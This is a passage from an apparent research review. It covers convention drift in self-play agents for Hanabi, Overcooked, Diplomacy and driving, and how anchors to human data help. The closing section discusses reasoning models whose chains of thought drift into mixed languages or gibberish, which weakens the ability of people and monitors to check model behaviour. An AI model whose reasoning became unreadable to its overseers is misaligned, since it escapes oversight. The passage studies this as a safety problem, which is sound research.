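Human team-mates may also dislike an agent that scores well. Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with rule-based agents and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. According to *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), people preferred the rule-based agents, although the scores were similar. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that players viewed the Other-Play agent negatively, citing a lack of mutual understanding, trust and comfort, and doubts about its performance.

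### Off-belief learning

In self-play, an agent learns what a hint implies from the way its copy uses hints, and the copy learns from the agent in turn. Off-belief learning breaks this loop. The agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed strategy π₀ had chosen them, but plans as if everyone will follow the new strategy π₁ from now on. The value of a position is

V(h) = E [ V_π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B_π₀(h).

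Here h is everything the player has seen, and s is a full state of the game, including the player's own hidden cards. B_π₀(h) gives the probability of each s, assuming all moves so far followed π₀, and V_π₁(s) is the expected score from s under the new strategy.

At level 1, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player has no reason to hint "green", so the hint tells Bob only that the card is green. Bob still sees a 2/9 chance that it is playable, so he doesn't play it. Alice can learn to give a second hint, "2", because Bob will act sensibly on what he literally knows.

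Hu and colleagues illustrate off-belief learning with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the lamp, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so agents paired from different runs gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

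Level 2 repeats the process with the level 1 strategy as π₀. A hint now carries more information, because a level 1 player would have had a reason to give it. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in play, so in theory separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions.

The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The clone is a network trained by supervised learning to imitate people's moves on an online game site. The self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

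| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents | With a clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost 21 points using grounded information alone, so conventions add only about three points for these agents. The higher levels also do better with the clone, although their training used no human data. Level 4 still scores about seven points less with the clone than with level 4 partners. The clone's mistakes may explain part of this gap, since it averaged only 17.46 points in three-player games with copies of itself.

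### The convention gap

A low cross-play score shows that two players' conventions differ, but not which conventions or when they matter. Fukushima and colleagues proposed a more direct measure. For every card someone plays, they calculate the probability that it will fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. For Bob's green card, this is 7/9. The full calculation considers all the cards in the hand together, because a hint about one card also limits what the others can be. Then

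convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

If five plays have literal failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, the average is 40%. If only one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 20% and the gap is +20 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. But a positive gap does not prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who simply tends to hint playable cards also produces one.

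*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) used the measure to compare people with five levels of off-belief agents. The human data came from 425 two-player games on hanab.live.

| Players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agents | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 agents | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
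| Level 5 agents | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The gap does not measure skill. People had a larger gap than level 5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points per game to the agents' 24.16.

About three quarters of the level 5 gap comes from the convention in Bob's example, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. When level 5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint had pointed to it, the literal failure probability was 41.1%, but only 0.8% of the plays failed, a gap of +40.3 points that almost matches the human +40.9. The agents therefore learned a convention that people use, even though they never saw a human game. This convention may be less arbitrary than most, since it follows fairly naturally from assuming that a partner has a reason for each hint.

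People also hint at one card to tell a partner to play a different one. Hanabi players call this a finesse, and they agree in advance which position in the hand it refers to. In the clearest human cases, a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that had never received a hint. By the literal calculation, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. For all plays that followed a colour hint about a different card, the human gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 at level 5. Such plays made up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5 plays.

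Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express a finesse, because it interprets each hint as if the fixed strategy from the level below had given it. But people did not have to invent the finesse during play, because the hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. Even pairs who were nearly strangers had a gap of +22.1 points. The results describe players who had been taught conventions, and results for casual players might be quite different.

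The human gap also varied with the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older set of 2,040 games, each pairing one of 228 people with one of three hand-written agents. Full and Intentional chose hints by reasoning about how to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer did not. The cards people played carried similar literal risk with all three agents (38% to 41%), but the human gap was +24.1 points with Full, +20.2 with Intentional and only +6.2 with Outer. The difference between Outer and the other two also appeared when the same person had played with both kinds of agent.

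When people played with an AI partner, cards that no hint had pointed to failed especially often. Of these cards, 84.3% failed, more than the literal rate of 72.2%. In human pairs, 22.3% failed, far below the literal rate of 68.5%. The two groups were made up of different people, so this does not prove that a human convention caused the failures, but it is the pattern to expect when a person acts on a meaning that the partner never intended.

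### Blocking one convention or several

Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when agents lose a convention. Whenever a level 5 agent was about to make a certain type of play, they blocked it and used the agent's next-best move instead, without retraining the network. As a control, they blocked random plays equally often, since any interruption can lower the score.

Blocking the type of play that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking at the same rate also lowered it by 0.27. When the eight types that contributed most were blocked one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice as much.

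The difference seems to arise because meaning moves to other situations. In another test, Fukushima and Puphal barred agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The agents often waited a turn and played the card anyway. The share of plays on cards with older hints rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap on those plays rose from +6.4 to +17.5 points. The agents lost 2.03 points under this rule. When the researchers instead barred agents from ever playing a card that only colour hints had pointed to, the loss rose to 5.77 points and the overall gap fell to +3.5.

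Removing conventions one at a time can therefore make each look unimportant, even when the agents depend heavily on them as a group. It can also leave most of the private meaning in place. To find out how much a set of conventions matters, a researcher has to block the likely substitutes together. The agents in this experiment found substitutes without further training, and a model that continued training might find more. Fukushima and Puphal therefore treat the losses they measured as upper limits on what retrained agents would lose.

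### Overcooked with and without human data

The research version of Overcooked is simpler than Hanabi in that both players can see the whole kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same reward. The conventions concern who does which job, which pot to use and which way to walk around the counter.

Carroll and colleagues tested whether human data would make an agent a better partner. For each of five kitchens, they collected between 12 and 17 games played by pairs of people. They used half the data to train a clone of human play, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this clone as its partner. A second clone, trained on the other half, stood in for people in early tests.

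They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human clone scored significantly higher overall than an agent trained by self-play and one trained in a population of other agents. It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its lead was smaller than in the tests with the clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the clone could not do.

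In a kitchen with two pots, one self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to take soup from it, while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents relied on everyone moving in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route.

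Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that an agent could learn this flexibility from machines alone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, saving each one at the start, halfway to its final reward and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved versions and train a new agent to work with every one of them.

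The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the early versions act as unskilled partners. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Training with the early versions as well as the finished ones raised the agent's average from 4.7 to 10.6 deliveries per game when it played with a model trained to imitate human play.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitated people (p < 0.001 for each). People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every other agent. It used the two pots about as evenly as people did, although it was trained without human data.

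Strouse and colleagues collected only five games between people per kitchen and used half of the data to train the human-data agent's partner, so this result does not show that human data is useless. They suggest that combining human data with varied partners might work better than either alone.

Fictitious Co-Play taught the agent to notice what its partner was doing and fit in, but it did not teach the agent human conventions either. Overcooked suits this approach because a cook can see which way the partner is walking, whereas a Hanabi player often has to interpret a hint before finding out what the partner meant. When Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents in Hanabi, though not in the same two-stage way, the agents did not achieve high cross-play scores.

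Varied training partners do not help if they all lack a preference that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's moves and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the game's reward, and none preferred tomatoes.

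A later agent, CoMeDi, trained with partners chosen to have different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study of 25 people who played with four agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only agent to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### How long a trained agent takes to adapt

If an agent has learned the wrong conventions, it might still correct itself by playing with its new partner. Nekoei and colleagues tested this in Hanabi. They took agents trained by self-play, Other-Play and off-belief learning, and let each continue learning with five unfamiliar partners, one at a time. The partners were other AI agents, and their strategies stayed fixed. To measure how quickly an agent adapted over T games, they used

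R_T = T · C* − E [ C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T ],

where C_t is the score in game t and C* is the highest possible score, 25. The result is the total number of points the pair missed while the agent was learning.

The agents needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained with a different method or network design. Even after careful tuning, no method adapted well to a group of partners in fewer than thousands of games.

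Methods designed for unknown partners gave little or no advantage in adaptation speed. Plain self-play agents usually adapted as fast as off-belief agents. With the most varied partners, both started at the same score, but the self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 games and the off-belief agent overtook it only after 200,000. The off-belief agent reached the highest final score, but one of the five partners was itself an off-belief agent. Agents trained with Other-Play did worse than the same agents trained without it.

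A method that works well with strangers at first therefore does not necessarily learn quickly from them. Nekoei and colleagues point out that none of the agents had practised adapting during their original training. A human partner would also adapt, which might help, but no person could play close to a million games with an agent.

### Learning from a few thousand human games

Another way to correct an agent is to train it on recorded human games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark, AH2AC2, to test how well this works when such games are scarce. They collected 147,621 games from hanab.live but released only 3,079, about 2%. Developers can train an agent on these and submit it to play 1,000 games with human proxies, which are agents the researchers trained on the full collection. The proxies stay on a private server so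 that nobody can train against them.

Dizdarević and colleagues tried off-belief learning, Fictitious Co-Play, an agent trained with a clone of human play, and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that it was still very hard, with current methods, to produce agents compatible with people in games with hidden information.

An experiment by Fukushima and Puphal shows that a small set of human games can leave things out. They trained a clone on 1,700 of the two-player games from AH2AC2 and had it play with a level 5 agent. The clone learned the common convention well. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint about that card, its gap was +59.9 points, close to the level 5 agent's +56.8.

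The clone did not reproduce the finesse. On plays after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. When the clone played its newest card without a hint pointing to it, the play failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays but not when to make them. As a check, Fukushima and Puphal trained another clone on the same amount of level 5 play, and that clone kept most of the level 5 pattern of conventions.

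The human clone lost what it had rarely seen. In the AH2AC2 games, players played their newest card without a hint pointing to it in only 1.1% of plays, and an older unhinted card in 0.7%. Human examples in the ten-word game corrected only the words they covered, and the clone similarly picked up only the conventions that appeared often. Off-belief agents had already found most of these without human help.

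More data might fix this. Clones of level 5 play became steadily more faithful as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. The AH2AC2 proxies learned from far more human games than the clone did, and Fukushima and Puphal did not test them. If the proxies have also lost the rarer conventions, an agent could do well on the benchmark and still misread a human partner's finesse.

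## Self-play with human data in Diplomacy and driving

The Hanabi clone learned from a small set of human games and then stood in for human players. A clone of human behaviour can also serve as a human anchor during self-play, so that the agent can practise far more than people could while staying close to how they act. Researchers have tried this in the board game Diplomacy and in simulated traffic, where players have their own goals but still need to know what to expect from each other.

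### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including a rival's. Players can rarely get far without allies, although only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their orders.

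If a game ends in a draw, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. On each turn, one neural network proposes actions for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. A search then looks for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Both networks learn from the result.

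DORA first learned a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it and could practise beforehand as often as they liked. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

In the seven-player game, DORA was very strong among copies of itself but did much worse among human-like opponents. The researchers tested it with SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot averaged 11.0%, below an equal share of one seventh (14.3%). A single SearchBot playing six copies of DORA averaged only 1.1%.

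It did not carry over to a second DORA either. When the researchers retrained the agent from a different random start, one copy of either version scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. This matches the Hanabi cross-play result, even though Diplomacy players are mostly rivals.

The number of players matters because the guarantee that equilibrium strategies offer in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to seven players. DORA only approximates such a strategy, and an opponent trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time, but DORA did not need to share any conventions with people to beat them. In the seven-player game, the scores still add up to a constant, but two players can gain together at the expense of a third if they agree on whom to attack, which unit will move and which will support it. A support order only counts if it exactly matches the move. If one player supports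 an attack on one province while the ally attacks another, the support is wasted, even if both plans were sensible.

Starting from human play helped, but the benefit shrank as self-play went on. Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agents' networks on human games before self-play. The best agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. During training, this agent kept using the original network, trained on human games, to propose actions. When the researchers let self-play change that network too, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

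### An anchor in every search

The remedy came from work on search, in which a game program looks ahead before it moves. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added a penalty to search for departing from a policy that imitates people. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than the imitation policy did and won more than 85% of their games against it.

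Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought this penalty into self-play. They called their agent Diplodocus. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network to imitate the stronger half of players in about 46,000 online games. Freeze one copy as the anchor τ, and use another as the agent's starting point.
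2. On each turn of self-play, have the agent's network propose up to 50 actions for each of the seven players.
3. Search for an equilibrium among these actions over 256 rounds. In each round, every player draws a penalty weight λ at random from a fixed set and chooses an action by the formula below.
4. Play an action from the search, and train the agent's networks on the results.
5. Repeat from step 2, with the same frozen anchor throughout.

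In the search, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp( ( Q(a) + λ log τ(a) ) / ( κ + λ ) ).

Here Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and τ(a) is its probability under the anchor. As the search goes on, κ shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the solution to the penalised objective introduced earlier, with λ in place of β.

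Suppose people choose one action ten times as often as another. With λ at 0.1, the rarer action becomes equally likely once its expected score is 0.1 × ln 10 higher, or about 23 percentage points. With λ at 0.0001, an advantage of 0.023 percentage points is enough. So the higher λ is, the more closely a player sticks to human habits. When λ is low, the player chooses whatever scores best and follows people only if the choice is nearly a tie.

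Drawing λ at random prepares the agent for a mixture of such players. In real games, Diplodocus searches again with the same anchor and assumes the other players' λ values range from 0.0001 to 0.1. It chooses its own actions with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its opening is more like a human's. After the opening, the human data affects its play mainly through its predictions of other players' moves and its evaluation of positions.

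### Playing against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. Diplodocus-High had trained with larger penalty weights than Diplodocus-Low. The researchers also entered two other agents, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had trained to do as well as possible against a clone of human play, much like the Overcooked agent of Carroll and colleagues.

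Each agent played 50 games. The ranks are by Elo rating, which adjusts for opponents' strength, among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor throughout | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor throughout | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Clone as opponent | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
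| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot, but its lead over DORA is much clearer. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share among seven players (about 14%), so it was about average in the seven-player game, although it had beaten leading players one on one.

Three expert players also reviewed games from each agent without knowing which was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. One thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do. The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another called very weak, though they had seen different games.

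DORA used no human data, so the tournament does not separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of starting from human play. A comparison among AI agents comes closer to separating them. An agent that started from human play and then trained without an anchor averaged 15% in a mixed population, against 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. That population somewhat favoured Diplodocus, since six of the eight agents in it used human-regularised search or responded directly to a clone of human play.

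The researchers also used about 630 human games held back from training to measure how often each network's most likely action matched the human player's. Without the anchor, agents moved away from human play as training went on, including the agent that had started from human play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

### Driving with half an hour of human data

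Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, showed how agents trained by self-play can fail to learn existing traffic conventions. Ten agents learned to reach their goals in a simple grid of streets. In some training runs they all settled on one side of the road, and in others on the opposite side. Agents from runs with incompatible conventions did badly together.

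In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human driving data it takes to prevent such problems in more realistic traffic. Their two-stage method uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 500,000 nine-second recordings of real streets.

In the first, a network learns to imitate the human driver of the recording car. The researchers trained separate versions on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving, then froze each one as an anchor.

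In the second, a new network learns to drive from scratch by self-play, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. It practises for 20 billion steps, the equivalent of about 63 years. The reward is sparse: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in it mentions speed, lanes or giving way. Those have to come from the penalty,

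λ · D( τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o) ),

where o is what the agent can see, τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training and λ is 0.075.

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy. Like mixing human data into the translation game, it penalises the policy for no longer doing things that people do. If the anchor brakes half the time and swerves half the time in a given situation, and the policy brakes 99% of the time, the divergence is about 1.6, compared with about 0.6 in the Diplomacy direction. *SPACeR* (2025), an earlier driving method that also kept a human reference model throughout self-play, used the Diplomacy direction. Researchers have not isolated how much this choice matters.

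To test the policies, the researchers let each one control a single car while all other traffic replayed its recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. SMART, the comparison model, learns by imitating recorded traffic. The table shows percentages over 10,000 scenes that the models had not trained on.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal safely |
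|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

With 30 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that had imitated the full dataset. The remaining collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated that the change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of at-fault collisions after self-play alone and in 2.0% with an anchor.

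The anchor did not need to drive well. On its own, the 30-minute anchor safely reached its goal in only 37% of scenes. The agent learned most of its skill through self-play, and the anchor influenced how the agent used that skill.

### Is a little human data enough?

The other columns are less favourable. With ten minutes of human data, the agent caused fewer collisions but was involved in more overall (3.9% against 2.7% for self-play alone). Every anchored agent also left the road more often. With 30 minutes of data, the drop in collisions and the rise in off-road driving roughly cancelled out, and the share of safe arrivals barely changed (96.8% against 96.7%).

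Speed may be part of the explanation. Agents trained by self-play alone finished in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for anchored ones, and a replayed car cannot brake for a slower car in front of it. The rate of collisions that were not the agent's fault was 0.6% with self-play alone, 2.5% with the ten-minute anchor and 1.3% with the 30-minute one. Real drivers might have avoided many of these collisions. The off-road rate fell slightly as the anchors improved, which suggests that poor anchors passed on some of their mistakes to the agents.

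Replayed traffic is also an imperfect test of coordination, because the recorded drivers don't respond to the agent. Agents that trained directly in replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of these tests, a lower rate than any agent in the table, but they collided more often with copies of themselves.

The researchers therefore ran another test in 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths, using simple rule-based drivers that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Against replayed traffic in these scenes, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. Against the rule-based drivers, which could react, it lowered them only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the three-hour anchor lowered them only to 3.6%. Safe arrivals stayed at 89% in all three cases. The rule-based drivers were not people either, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how far any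 of these results would hold on real roads.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out much of what the agents took from people. The maps and each road user's starting position and destination came from the recordings. A car usually began in a lane that a human driver had chosen, facing the right way, and had to reach the place where that driver was a few seconds later. An agent could learn a good deal from this alone about which side of the road to use. The agents trained on up to 50,000 such scenes, which together cover 125 hours of traffic.

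These scenes reduced collisions more than the anchor did. With the 30-minute anchor, at-fault collisions among replayed traffic fell from 14% when the agent trained on ten scenes to 0.7% when it trained on 50,000. With all 50,000 scenes, adding the anchor lowered the rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. The experiment shows that developers need very few examples of how people steer and brake if they already have many records of where people start and where they go.

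The anchor made the driving more human. The agent's score on a standard test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, although it drove less safely. The biggest change was in pace. The agent's average distance ahead of or behind the human driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, while its sideways distance from the human path fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. Much of the anchor's effect was to make the agent less hasty, which is more a change in style than a change in convention.

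### Prevention and repair

In both Diplomacy and driving, the anchor to human data was in place throughout self-play. These experiments therefore show that human data can prevent drift, but not that it can repair an agent that has already drifted.

Lerer and Peysakhovich give a reason to expect a difference in games where following a convention brings more reward the more closely others follow it. They prove that training an agent with examples of a convention can increase the number of starting points from which it learns that convention, and never reduces it. In their traffic game, adding a few examples to self-play was enough for agents to learn which side of the road to drive on. The examples came from other trained agents, which stood in for an existing society.

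One of their small games shows why timing could matter. Five agents each choose A or B and score a point for every other agent that made the same choice. Suppose A is the human convention and a human anchor makes it ten times as likely as B. Early in training, when the others choose at random, both options earn 2 points on average, so even a tiny penalty for departing from the anchor makes an agent ten times as likely to choose A as B. Once all the others play B, switching to A reduces an agent's score from 4 points to 0. The penalty weight β must then exceed 4 / ln 10, about 1.7, before the agent is more likely to choose A than B.

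Repair is still possible, because a developer could raise the penalty for a while or change all the agents at once. Some habits should also be easier to change than others. A hasty driver can slow down even if no one else does, but can't safely switch to the other side of the road unless other drivers switch too.

No published study appears to have taken a Diplomacy or driving agent trained through self-play alone, added a human anchor, and tested whether the agent's conventions changed. Lowe and colleagues added human data after self-play in the ten-word game, but they used imitation without an anchor.

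In a test from the Diplomacy project, Bakhtin and colleagues added the anchored search only when the agent played, after training had ended. The search helped greatly if the networks had also trained with the anchor, but only slightly if they had just imitated people. Neither kind of network had drifted, so the test doesn't directly show whether the search can correct drift. A drifted network would also be harder to correct because the search considers only the actions that the network proposes, so the anchor cannot restore a human action that the network no longer proposes.

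In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained an agent through self-play in many Overcooked kitchens, then had it imitate human games. It modelled human players better than a network trained only on the same human data, and agents that trained with this model cooperated better with simulated people. Self-play skills can therefore be a useful base for learning human behaviour. But the researchers aimed to build stand-ins for people, and they did not test whether the agent's old conventions had gone or would return with more self-play.

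Developers have begun to correct driving agents after self-play training, but with more machine experience. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a point before it failed, often because it had waited too long for a gap in traffic, and let it try again in more cautious or more aggressive styles. If a retry succeeded twice without causing new accidents for others, the agent learned to imitate it. This took 1% as much practice as the original training and resolved many of the failures. Because the successful retries came from the agent itself, they could teach it to finish more journeys but not what a human driver would expect. Cornelisse and colleagues propose a later stage of training on difficult human examples, but have not yet tried it.

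## Reasoning models whose writing becomes hard to read

If training rewards only a reasoning model's answer, its chain of thought has to be useful only to the model. Since 2025, researchers have found mixed languages, odd uses of words and occasional gibberish in chains of thought. The prose models write for users also seems to be getting harder to read. Unreadable reasoning is a safety problem because people and monitoring programs read chains of thought to check what a model is doing.

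### What a check on the answer leaves open

Call the question x, the chain of thought z and the answer y. The probability that the model gives answer y is

π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) · π(y|x, z),

summed over all possible chains of thought. A verifiable reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else pushes this total up, and it makes no difference which chains contribute. If the model swapped every English word in z for a private one and drew the same conclusions from the private words, the total would not change.

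The same network writes and reads this text, so every update changes both how it writes and how it reads. Unlike in the negotiation game, there is no separate listener to freeze.

The reward also applies to the whole text at once. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of outputs for the same question, and each output gets the score

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

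If 4 of 16 outputs are right, each of the four scores about +1.73 and each of the other twelve about −0.58. Training makes every word in an output more or less likely according to that one score, so an odd word in a correct output is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If the odd word doesn't affect the answer, the increases and decreases in its likelihood should roughly cancel out over many questions. If it helps the model reach the right answer, it will become more common, whether or not a person could understand why it helps.

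Such a model stays close to human language mostly because it started out by learning from human text. It learned from that text which steps follow from which, and it can use that knowledge most easily in human words.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a model pretrained mostly on English and Chinese text and used GRPO to train it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They rewarded only right answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. They left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

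The result, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought.

The training included a weak KL penalty, but the researchers replaced its reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. Over 10,400 steps, they did this about 25 times. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model's language could change but did not keep it close to human text.

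For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

If a right answer adds 1 to the reward, a chain of thought with 10% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.1. Mixing languages to that extent still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

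DeepSeek reports that the reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. It tested this on a smaller model with seven billion parameters, which did about as well in mathematics as it did without the reward and slightly worse in coding. The effect on performance could differ in larger models.

The correction was also narrow, because the reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. A chain of English words with private meanings would earn the full reward. Later training for helpfulness did not correct the reasoning either, because its reward model scored only the final summary. DeepSeek limited the scoring this way to avoid interfering with how the model reasoned.

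The problem has persisted in less common languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning went on, reasoning reverted to the dominant pretraining language, and performance in low-resource languages fell sharply. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a small model distilled from R1 in eight languages. Its reasoning stayed in the right language for English and Chinese, but not for Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

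Language mixing is a mild case of drift, and perhaps not drift at all, because bilingual people mix languages themselves and could still follow much of this text.

### Gibberish that may help the model

Jose (2025) seemed to offer more serious evidence, reporting that leading reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) says Jose also found that removing these passages considerably reduced performance, so they were apparently useful to the model.

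Part of this evidence has not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. The model attempted 100 graduate-level science problems three times each, and GPT-4o graded the legibility of its reasoning. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the share of right answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

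Nostalgebraist believed the original host had set R1 up incorrectly. A badly configured server can make R1 produce strings of unrelated words, in its answers as well as its reasoning. Jose accepted that the faulty setup had contaminated the R1 results and that the paper did not support some of its conclusions.

Jose still thinks that models get some use out of illegible text. Removing a passage shows only whether the model does better with it than without it. A readable passage might work just as well, or better. Jose had also drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although the relation was positive for some questions and negative for others.

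The rerun also does not explain other models' odd reasoning. nostalgebraist writes that on the same kind of question, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 is strange but readable at first and soon becomes much stranger. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning with the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a plan for the final code. A faulty server is a less likely explanation there, but such fragments do not show whether the strange words helped the model.

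### Three theorems about drift

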